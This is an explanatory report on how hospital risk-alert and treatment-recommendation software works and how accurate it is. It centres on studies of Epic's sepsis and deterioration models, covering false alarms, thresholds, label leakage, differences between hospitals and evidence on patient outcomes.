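# Clinical decision-support systems that prioritise patients or recommend treatments: safety and accountability

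## What clinical decision-support systems do

Clinical decision-support software gives a clinician a warning, a risk score, a priority or a recommended treatment for a particular patient, and the clinician decides whether to act on it. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional design, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised store of medical knowledge and presents an assessment. Researchers built the first such systems in the 1970s, mostly as academic projects that took a lot of time to use and connected poorly with other hospital systems. Many current systems run inside the electronic health record, the database that holds a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions.

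Early systems used rules that experts had written. Many newer ones use statistical models fitted to the records of past patients, and the latest use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write answers in ordinary prose. All of them fit into roughly the same sequence of events.

### From data to treatment

A hypothetical 71-year-old man is on a general ward with pneumonia. At 4 a.m., a nurse measures his breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level and types them into his record. The laboratory adds his blood results. A model that predicts deterioration uses these values, his age and earlier readings to compute a score of 62 on a scale from 0 to 100.

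The patient's score meets the alert threshold of 60 that the hospital set, so the software notifies the nurse in charge and the team that responds to emergencies on the wards. A doctor examines him. She may order a scan, move him to intensive care, or conclude that he is feverish but stable and override the alert. Her orders and the next set of measurements go into the record, and the model computes a new score from them.

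The Deterioration Index is a widely used product of this type from Epic Systems, whose record software has about 41% of the US inpatient market. It predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tested Epic's tools on more than 2.3 million patients in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They write that hospitals use deterioration scores to trigger a visit from the emergency team, closer monitoring or a move to more intensive care.

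A hospital may also use the score to sort a list of patients, so that those with higher scores are seen earlier, or the software may turn it into a written recommendation. Whatever its form, the output has to reach someone who can use it. An accurate alert about the man with pneumonia is useless if it goes to a doctor whose shift has ended. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* cites a common rule of thumb, the "five rights", under which a system must deliver the right information to the right person, in the right format, through the right channel and at the right time.

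### The kinds of system

The oldest and still most common decision-support systems follow fixed rules. If a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and a doctor prescribes a drug that strengthens its effect, the system displays a warning. Anyone can read and check such a rule. But it takes little of the clinical context into account, so the same warning may appear when the doctor chose the combination on purpose and is already monitoring the patient.

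Risk scores use a calculation instead of a written rule. Besides deterioration, hospitals use them to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), death in intensive care, and readmission within 30 days of going home. Image-flagging tools apply similar calculations to medical images. For example, the software examines a head scan, marks a suspected bleed, and may move that scan to the top of the radiologist's list.

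In emergency departments, a triage nurse gives each arriving patient a level of urgency, which helps determine the order in which patients are treated. Software can suggest that level or estimate something related to it. One Epic model estimates whether a patient will need a hospital bed. Patel and colleagues found only one outside test of this model, done at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It covered about 329,000 patients, a quarter of whom needed a bed. Needing a bed is different from needing urgent treatment, because a patient who will certainly stay overnight may be able to wait two hours, while one who needs treatment within minutes may go home the same evening.

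Treatment recommenders propose what to do for a patient. For example, they can suggest an antibiotic, a choice that depends on the likely bacteria, the patient's other characteristics and local guidelines. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* reports that most systems in healthcare still apply rules from experts and guidelines, while a minority use machine learning to find patterns in data. The quality of a rule-based system's advice depends on the experts, while that of a machine-learning system depends on how complete and relevant its data are.

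Language-model assistants answer questions asked in ordinary words, sometimes using the patient's record. The clinician can ask follow-up questions, which rule-based alerts don't allow. Some developers are now extending these assistants into "agents" that carry out several steps, such as searching the record, looking up a guideline and drafting a plan. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic argue that an agent may gather information and prepare actions, but a clinician should approve any high-impact action. Their article is a viewpoint written by authors with industry affiliations, and it describes how agents should work more than how they have performed.

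### How many hospitals use them

The best recent count of US hospitals using AI comes from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 American Hospital Association survey, weighted to represent the country. About 81% of hospitals used AI. For clinical purposes, 70% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients, 59% to identify outpatients at high risk, 55% to help interpret medical images and 41% to recommend treatments. The survey also listed "clinical decision support" as a separate use, which 54% reported, though the other four uses are decision support too.

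These figures show how many hospitals have a tool but give very little information about how much they use it. A hospital that runs a risk score on one ward counts the same as one that runs it on every ward. The form had no item for emergency triage. It covered only predictive models and generative AI, so it left out rule-based warnings, which nearly every hospital probably has because the US government requires decision support in the record systems it certifies.

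The trend in hospitals' use of predictive AI is less clear than the current level. Richwine and colleagues report that 57% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated into the health record in 2025, and they cite a figure of 71% for 2024. Differences in the wording of the two surveys' questions may explain the drop better than hospitals switching off their models.

Adoption is also uneven. Hospitals in a larger health system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics. Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, found the same pattern in the same survey and suggest that shared staff, infrastructure and oversight may explain the difference. If so, an independent hospital that buys a tool may have fewer people to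 check it.

### How to measure accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs a risk score on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will develop the condition it predicts. The figures are invented.

| | Develops the condition | Does not develop it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Here it flags 30 of 50, or 60%, and misses the other 20. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The other 95 are false alarms. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 30 of 125, or 24%.

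A system with 90% specificity can therefore still be wrong in three out of four alerts, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. The 10% of healthy patients it wrongly flags outnumber the 60% of sick patients it correctly flags. PPV therefore changes with how common the condition is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients developed it and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, there would be 120 correct alerts and 80 false ones, and the PPV would rise to 60%.

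The threshold matters as much. Suppose the hospital lowers it until sensitivity reaches 80% and specificity falls to 80%. Missed cases drop from 20 to 10, but false alarms double from 95 to 190 and PPV falls to about 17%. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, so the hospital needs a better model or better data to do that.

Real scores involve the same trade-off. Patel and colleagues give figures for the Deterioration Index from a 2024 study of seven hospitals. At a threshold of 41, the index caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct, or about 16 false alarms for each correct alert. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the share of correct alerts to 14%, but the index then caught only 24% of the patients who deteriorated.

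Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all change with the threshold, so developers often publish a measure that does not, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. In the invented hospital, pairing each of the 50 patients who develop the condition with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs. If the patient who develops the condition has the higher score in 40,375 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect score 1. In the seven-hospital study, the Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.80 at either threshold, which sounds respectable but does not show that 94% of the alerts could be false.

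Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and outcomes. Of the 125 patients with alerts, 30 (24%) developed the condition. The model was well calibrated for that group if it gave them an average risk of 24%, but it overstated their risk twofold if it gave them 48%. AUROC does not detect this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. The size of the predicted risk also matters when a doctor weighs it against the side effects of a drug.

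### What hospitals hope for, and what can go wrong

Hospitals adopt these systems for earlier detection, greater consistency and less work. A model can recompute a score every time new data arrive, while a doctor may see the patient once or twice a day. It applies the same calculation at any hour and can process a long record faster than a tired clinician can. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* lists faster diagnosis, efficiency and lower mental load among the reasons for the spread of AI in healthcare. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but only trials and careful comparisons can show whether patients fare better.

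A system can miss a case for several reasons. If the nurse types a breathing rate of 18 when the true rate is 28, the man's score may come out at 50, too low to trigger an alert. *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* warns that such a system is unlikely to detect an error in the initial information, so the error carries through to the decision. The model may also be wrong even when the data are right, for example because it learned from patients unlike him. Or the data may be right and the model may work as intended, but his score of 58 falls just under the threshold. In a system that sorts patients, the same faults put him too far down the list.

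False alarms arise mostly at the step where the system compares the score with the threshold. Patel and colleagues list the resulting harms as needless tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many unhelpful alerts. A clinician who has learned from false alarms to dismiss alerts may also dismiss a correct one.

Inappropriate treatment usually requires both a wrong output and a clinician who accepts it. The surgeons' white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* gives the examples of a language model that suggests a wrong drug dose and a biased risk model that leads a surgeon to offer too aggressive an operation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 publications, found that 31 raised concerns about patient safety. These included wrong advice passing straight into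 care, as well as automation bias and time pressure, which make clinicians more likely to accept bad advice.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates patient safety and tests medical devices, publishes a yearly list of the ten most pressing concerns. AI in diagnosis heads the 2026 list, ahead of reduced access to rural healthcare and the return of preventable diseases, according to ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*. ECRI says it worries that hospitals without strong safeguards and clinical oversight will see more missed, delayed and incorrect diagnoses.

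The ranking is based on judgement, not a count of injuries. According to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026), staff of ECRI and its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, proposed topics with supporting evidence, the public and members nominated others, and a panel of experts evaluated them. There are few counts of actual harm. When ECRI surveyed 124 people in 2026, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% did not know whether they had encountered an error, which may be the most revealing result. The sample is small, and the tools covered included software that writes up consultations.

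### Why responsibility is hard to place

A different party controls each step. The developer chooses the training data and what the model predicts. The hospital decides whether to buy the system, where to set the threshold and who receives the alert. The clinician decides what to do for the patient. If the man with pneumonia scores 58, no alert goes out and he dies, the developer can point out that the hospital set the threshold at 60. The hospital can reply that it relied on the developer's accuracy figures, the doctor can say that nobody alerted her, and all three statements may be true.

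A model's accuracy depends partly on the patients it is used on. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and offers them either unchanged or adjusted to the buyer's own patients. For its End-of-Life Care Index, Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.89, while the three outside studies that Patel and colleagues pooled gave 0.76. Part of that gap comes from differences in the patients: two of the outside studies looked only at people with cancer, and the third, on adults aged 65 or over, found 0.82. A developer's figure can therefore be reported honestly and still be wrong for another hospital. Local validation, a test on the hospital's own patients, would reveal the gap, but *Toward a responsible future* (2024), from a working group of more than 200 participants, reported a lack of established methods for evaluating such tools before or after they go into use.

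The three roles also overlap, because many hospitals are developers too. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals with predictive AI, 55% used models they had developed themselves, 74% used models from the company that supplies their record system and 68% used models from other companies. Roles are further complicated because only some of this software legally counts as a medical device.

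Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms that were built in-house, bought or developed jointly, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Economou, who described the collection, said that health systems still have no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event or a near miss. A hospital that cannot tell whether software played a part cannot begin to determine who is at fault when a computer gives bad medical advice, a question that dates from the systems of the 1970s.

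## Missed cases and false alarms in risk alerts

Sepsis alerts are a good example of how missed cases and false alarms arise, because researchers have tested one widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model, at many hospitals and in several ways. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes, and doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis until hours later.

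The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. An alert may lead a nurse or doctor to examine the patient, order blood tests or start antibiotics.

### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are correct depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have or develop the condition:

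PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who get a correct alert, and the denominator is that share plus the share who get a false alarm.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) supply real numbers for the formula in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the current version of the model on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%.

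- Correct alerts: 0.62 × 0.033 = 0.0205
- False alarms: 0.124 × 0.967 = 0.1199
- PPV: 0.0205 / (0.0205 + 0.1199) = 0.146

Out of 1,000 such hospitalisations, about 33 involve sepsis. The model flags 20 of those and misses 13. It also flags about 120 of the 967 without sepsis, so there are six false alarms for each correct alert. By these counts, about 14.3% of alerts are correct. Tuttle and colleagues report 14.5%, and the small difference comes from rounding.

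If the model caught every septic patient and specificity stayed the same, PPV would rise only to 22%. Raising specificity to 95% would bring PPV to 30%, even if the model still missed 38% of cases. When a condition is this rare, small differences in specificity have a large effect on PPV.

Sepsis is even rarer among children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments, where about 0.3% of visits involved sepsis. At that rate, a model with the Tufts sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV below 2%. The children's model was a different product, and it was less accurate than its developer had reported.

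### What a higher or lower threshold does

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the current Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. They used silent mode, in which the model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the results. The counts below, estimated from their percentages, show what happens when the hospital moves the threshold. They assume at most one alert per visit.

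| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold, set for 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 60% |
| Septic patients flagged | about 4,800 | about 3,500 |
| Missed cases | about 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| False alarms | about 37,000 | about 14,000 |
| PPV | 11% | 20% |

The higher threshold avoids about 23,000 false alarms but misses about 1,300 more septic patients, or roughly 18 fewer false alarms for each additional missed case. A hospital should choose the lower threshold only if it thinks finding one more septic patient is worth 18 unnecessary checks. If a check takes a nurse five minutes, 18 checks take an hour and a half, which seems reasonable for catching a deadly illness. The lower threshold looks much worse if clinicians respond to each alert with strong antibiotics.

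A higher threshold tends to produce later alerts as well as fewer of them, because a rising score passes 6 before it passes 10. The trade publication EHRIntelligence describes a study of the model's first version at five hospitals, in which thresholds of 8 to 10 improved specificity but missed more cases. At those thresholds, the model also gave less timely warning than two simpler scores.

Even within one hospital, the accuracy of a single threshold can vary between groups of patients. At Tufts, the threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but wrongly flagged 32% of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which should have raised the PPV, but the many false alarms made it lower than in the younger group (14% against 23%).

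### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospitalisations at their own hospital.

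Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, at a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 septic patients (67%), even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. According to University of Michigan IHPI, 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so clinicians who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case.

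A sepsis model is most useful when it finds patients whom clinicians would otherwise treat late. The Michigan model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, 60% received antibiotics in time anyway, but about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged only about one in five of the patients whose treatment was late, and it generated alerts on nearly 7,000 hospitalisations.

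#### Learning from what doctors had already noticed

Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, traced much of the gap between the two sets of figures to how Epic defined sepsis when training the model. Epic identified septic patients by billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or billed for would have counted as healthy in the training data.

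The model's inputs created a related problem, which researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as an input, so the order raises the patient's score, and at 12:15 the doctor gets an alert for the sepsis she already suspects. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1 p.m., a test that includes every score before then will count that alert as an early warning.

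In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues evaluated the same sepsis model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. Each time they used a different rule about which scores to include, to measure how much that choice affected the results.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
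| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before clinicians ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2024) describes the last result as no better than a coin toss. That result applies to most sepsis cases, because in 85% of septic hospitalisations clinicians had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

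Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Any model has less data early in a stay: the median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders in the record when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, and this extra loss most clearly suggests that the model was relying on clinicians' suspicions.

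#### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration "hypothetical" and said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold that suits an emergency team checking many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also pointed to the 183 patients the model might have helped.

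A different threshold would not have fixed the poor results, although Epic is right that different teams need different thresholds. Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The argument about tuning is stronger, since adjusting the model to Michigan's patients might have improved how it ranked them. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

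### Results from other hospitals

The meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's tools, by researchers at Northwell Health, suggests that the sepsis model's results in Michigan were fairly typical. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports pooled AUROCs of 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.70 for the readmission model, each below the range of uncertainty around Epic's own figure.

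The model's performance varies widely between hospitals around the average of 0.65. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of the first version covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

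Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested its first-generation models. It said the current sepsis model can be adjusted to each hospital and that an independent study of four health systems had validated it. The age of the tested models is a fair objection to using 0.65 as an estimate for the current product, but it offers less reassurance about hospitals that still use the original model. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

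### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company replaced its definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs that organs are failing. The new model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients.

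*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients. To compare them, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at each site that would catch 60% of septic patients.

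| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV was 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity.

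Even so, at least 74% of the patients the software flagged did not have sepsis, and it missed 40% of septic patients because the thresholds were set to catch only 60%. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but its PPV was lower than OHSU's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds varied even more between hospitals than the accuracy did. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, probably far fewer. A hospital therefore cannot simply adopt another hospital's threshold, even when both use the same software.

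The 60% figure also leaves out some septic patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour of a stay unless the patient has a blood count result, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no result. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, counting them as missed would cut sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Some were probably so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital with a slow laboratory will have more patients whom the model cannot help.

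#### Does it still follow the doctors?

Wong and colleagues repeated the test using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture of blood or another body fluid. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.) The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 1 had failed this test at Michigan, and the new result is the best evidence that version 2 can give clinicians new information.

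Dutta and colleagues offer somewhat weaker support. Excluding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUROC under Sepsis-3, but excluding those after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that there was no significant loss, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. The model's inputs still include medications and procedures, so a hospital has reason to repeat this check on its own patients.

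#### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

Some of the difference between sites comes from where in the hospital sepsis begins. At Emory, 72% of cases started in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that develops later, in someone already in hospital for another serious illness, is harder to predict. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal blood pressure or blood results, so these are less useful for identifying the patients with sepsis.

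The mix of patients can make a model seem more useful than it will be in practice. In the Mass General Brigham study, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. Ranking a patient with pneumonia above one with a sprained ankle improves a model's score, but doctors don't need help with that comparison. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, about whom doctors are more likely to be unsure.

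### One result per patient, or one per prediction

Most of these figures count each patient once, although the model scores each patient 96 times a day. Suppose a woman develops sepsis at noon on Thursday, after the model gave alerts on Monday morning, on Tuesday night and at 9 a.m. on Thursday. A per-patient evaluation of the kind Tuttle and colleagues examined uses her highest score from the eight hours before onset. It records one correct alert and leaves out the first two, although the nurse who answered them found no sepsis either time.

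The short stays of patients without sepsis make the system look even better in this comparison. The evaluation uses the highest score from their whole stay, but at Tufts half of them left within 4.7 hours and so had little time to set off a false alarm. The septic patients stayed a median of 6.8 days.

Tuttle and colleagues therefore also ran a per-prediction evaluation. For every hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the results. The model and patients were the same in both evaluations, but the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. At the same threshold of 25, PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from about six false alarms per correct alert to 24.

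The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers one regional health system over 11 weeks. Tufts also used the "global" version of the model, which Epic had not tuned to Tufts patients. In the four tuned systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the per-prediction AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for the next eight. The method may also explain some of the gap. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, and when patients are compared hour by hour, scoring everyone higher at the start does not improve a model's measured performance.

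The low PPV, however, appears in the tuned systems as well. Wong and colleagues calculated how many alerts staff would have to handle for each one that sepsis followed:

| Sepsis must begin within | PPV | Alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| 12 hours | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| The rest of the stay | 13–26% | 4–8 |

Which row is most relevant depends on what the alert is for. If it adds the patient to a list that a nurse reviews each shift, the alert is still useful when sepsis develops two days later, and four to eight alerts per case may be acceptable. If it calls a doctor to the bedside at once, the first two rows are closer to what she will experience. If the developer or hospital quotes only the per-patient figure, she will learn this only by using the alert on the ward.

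### Silencing repeat alerts

Hospitals often respond to this burden by silencing the alert for several hours after it first appears. Otherwise, a patient whose score stays above the threshold could set it off every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. Most of the remaining alerts were still false, because silencing doesn't make the model any better at identifying patients with sepsis.

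Silencing repeat alerts can also suppress ones that are needed. Suppose a man's score crosses the threshold at 2 a.m. because he is dehydrated. The nurse examines him, finds no sign of infection and dismisses the alert. At 7 a.m. he begins to develop sepsis and his score climbs again, but the software issues no new alert until 10. By then three hours have passed without a warning, and the nurse on the new shift may not know about the first alert.

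When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour silence after each alert to their per-prediction evaluation, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early in their stay, and the silence after these blocks later alerts that would have been correct. The same caveats about Tufts apply here. The scoring rule is also harsh, because an alert nine hours before onset counts as false even if a doctor could have used it. But the mechanism does not depend on the Tufts patients, and a hospital will miss the problem if it tests its model without the silence it plans to use.

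Both studies simulated silencing alerts for a fixed period. A hospital could instead allow a new alert if the score rises well above its level when the clinician dismissed the last one. This would bring back some false alarms, but clinicians would have had a second chance to respond to the man in the example before 10 a.m.

### What counts as sepsis

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing afterwards which patients had sepsis. No single test can establish this, so researchers apply one of several definitions to the patient's record. Dutta and colleagues compared three of these definitions using the same model and the same 198,494 visits.

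| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

More than twice as many cases met the Sepsis-3 definition as met SEP-1, so many alerts were correct under one definition and false under the other. The definition with the best AUROC did not have the highest positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. PPV was higher under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as septic. No threshold raised PPV above 50% under any of the three definitions.

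A developer could therefore report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same product without misstating anything. The difference between Michigan's 0.63 in 2021 and 0.82 in 2026 does not measure Epic's progress either, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues' comparison of the two versions is more reliable because it used the same patients and the same definition.

Sepsis-3 also has a weakness that no choice of threshold can fix. Researchers who apply it to hospital records count an infection as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Where the alerts are live, as they were in the four-system study, a false alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as septic and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 went into use, though all four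 sites had already been using alerts from version 1. Missed cases are harder to check for. If the model does not flag a patient with sepsis and no clinician tests or treats them, the results classify the patient as not having sepsis and the absence of an alert as correct.

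## Whether alerts improve what happens to patients

A correct alert helps a patient only if it reaches someone who has not already noticed the problem, that person acts, and the action works. In the Michigan test of the first Epic sepsis model, alerts could have prevented late treatment for only 183 of 2,552 septic patients (about 7%), and some of those would have recovered or died anyway.

Accuracy studies measure only whether the software flags the right patients. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke Health on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine*). The AUROC was excellent, between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites. However, a hospital could get the same results with the alerts switched off, so they don't show whether the alerts help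 patients.

To find out whether alerts benefit patients, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians received alerts with similar patients whose clinicians did not. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration. Yin, Li and colleagues point out that an accurate model can fail to help if nobody is clearly responsible for responding, or if clinicians don't trust it.

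### A before-and-after study of the Deterioration Index

In July 2026, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published a study of the Epic Deterioration Index in the journal NEJM AI. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 sites, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the New Jersey group that runs the hospitals. When a patient's score reached the highest-risk category, the software notified the rapid response team, the staff who attend emergencies on the wards. Becker's Hospital Review reports that team members got a text message giving the main reason for the alert.

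The share of high-risk patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the system to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) were 18% lower, an odds ratio of 0.82. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.76, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. At the original death rate, the adjusted ratio corresponds to roughly 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, compared with 45 from the raw percentages.

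Adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded. A before-and-after study cannot rule out other changes over the same period, such as changes in staffing or treatment. The hospitals might also have started sending more dying patients to hospices, which would lower the number of deaths in hospital without saving anyone.

The alerts may change which patients count as high-risk. Nurses who know about the score may measure vital signs more often and so pick up more brief abnormal readings, which would put more mildly ill patients over the threshold. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die, adding 242 patients who would have survived anyway lowers the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6%. Adjusting for severity of illness would remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

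Death rates among patients who scored just below the alert threshold would help test these explanations, but RWJBarnabas Health's statement gives them only for high-risk patients. Better staffing or a new treatment would probably have helped patients just below the threshold too, so a similar fall in their deaths would suggest that the alerts were not the main cause. If extra measurements had pushed mildly ill patients over the threshold, the group they came from should also have changed. The comparison would be less useful for ruling out a change that affected only the sickest patients, such as greater hospice use.

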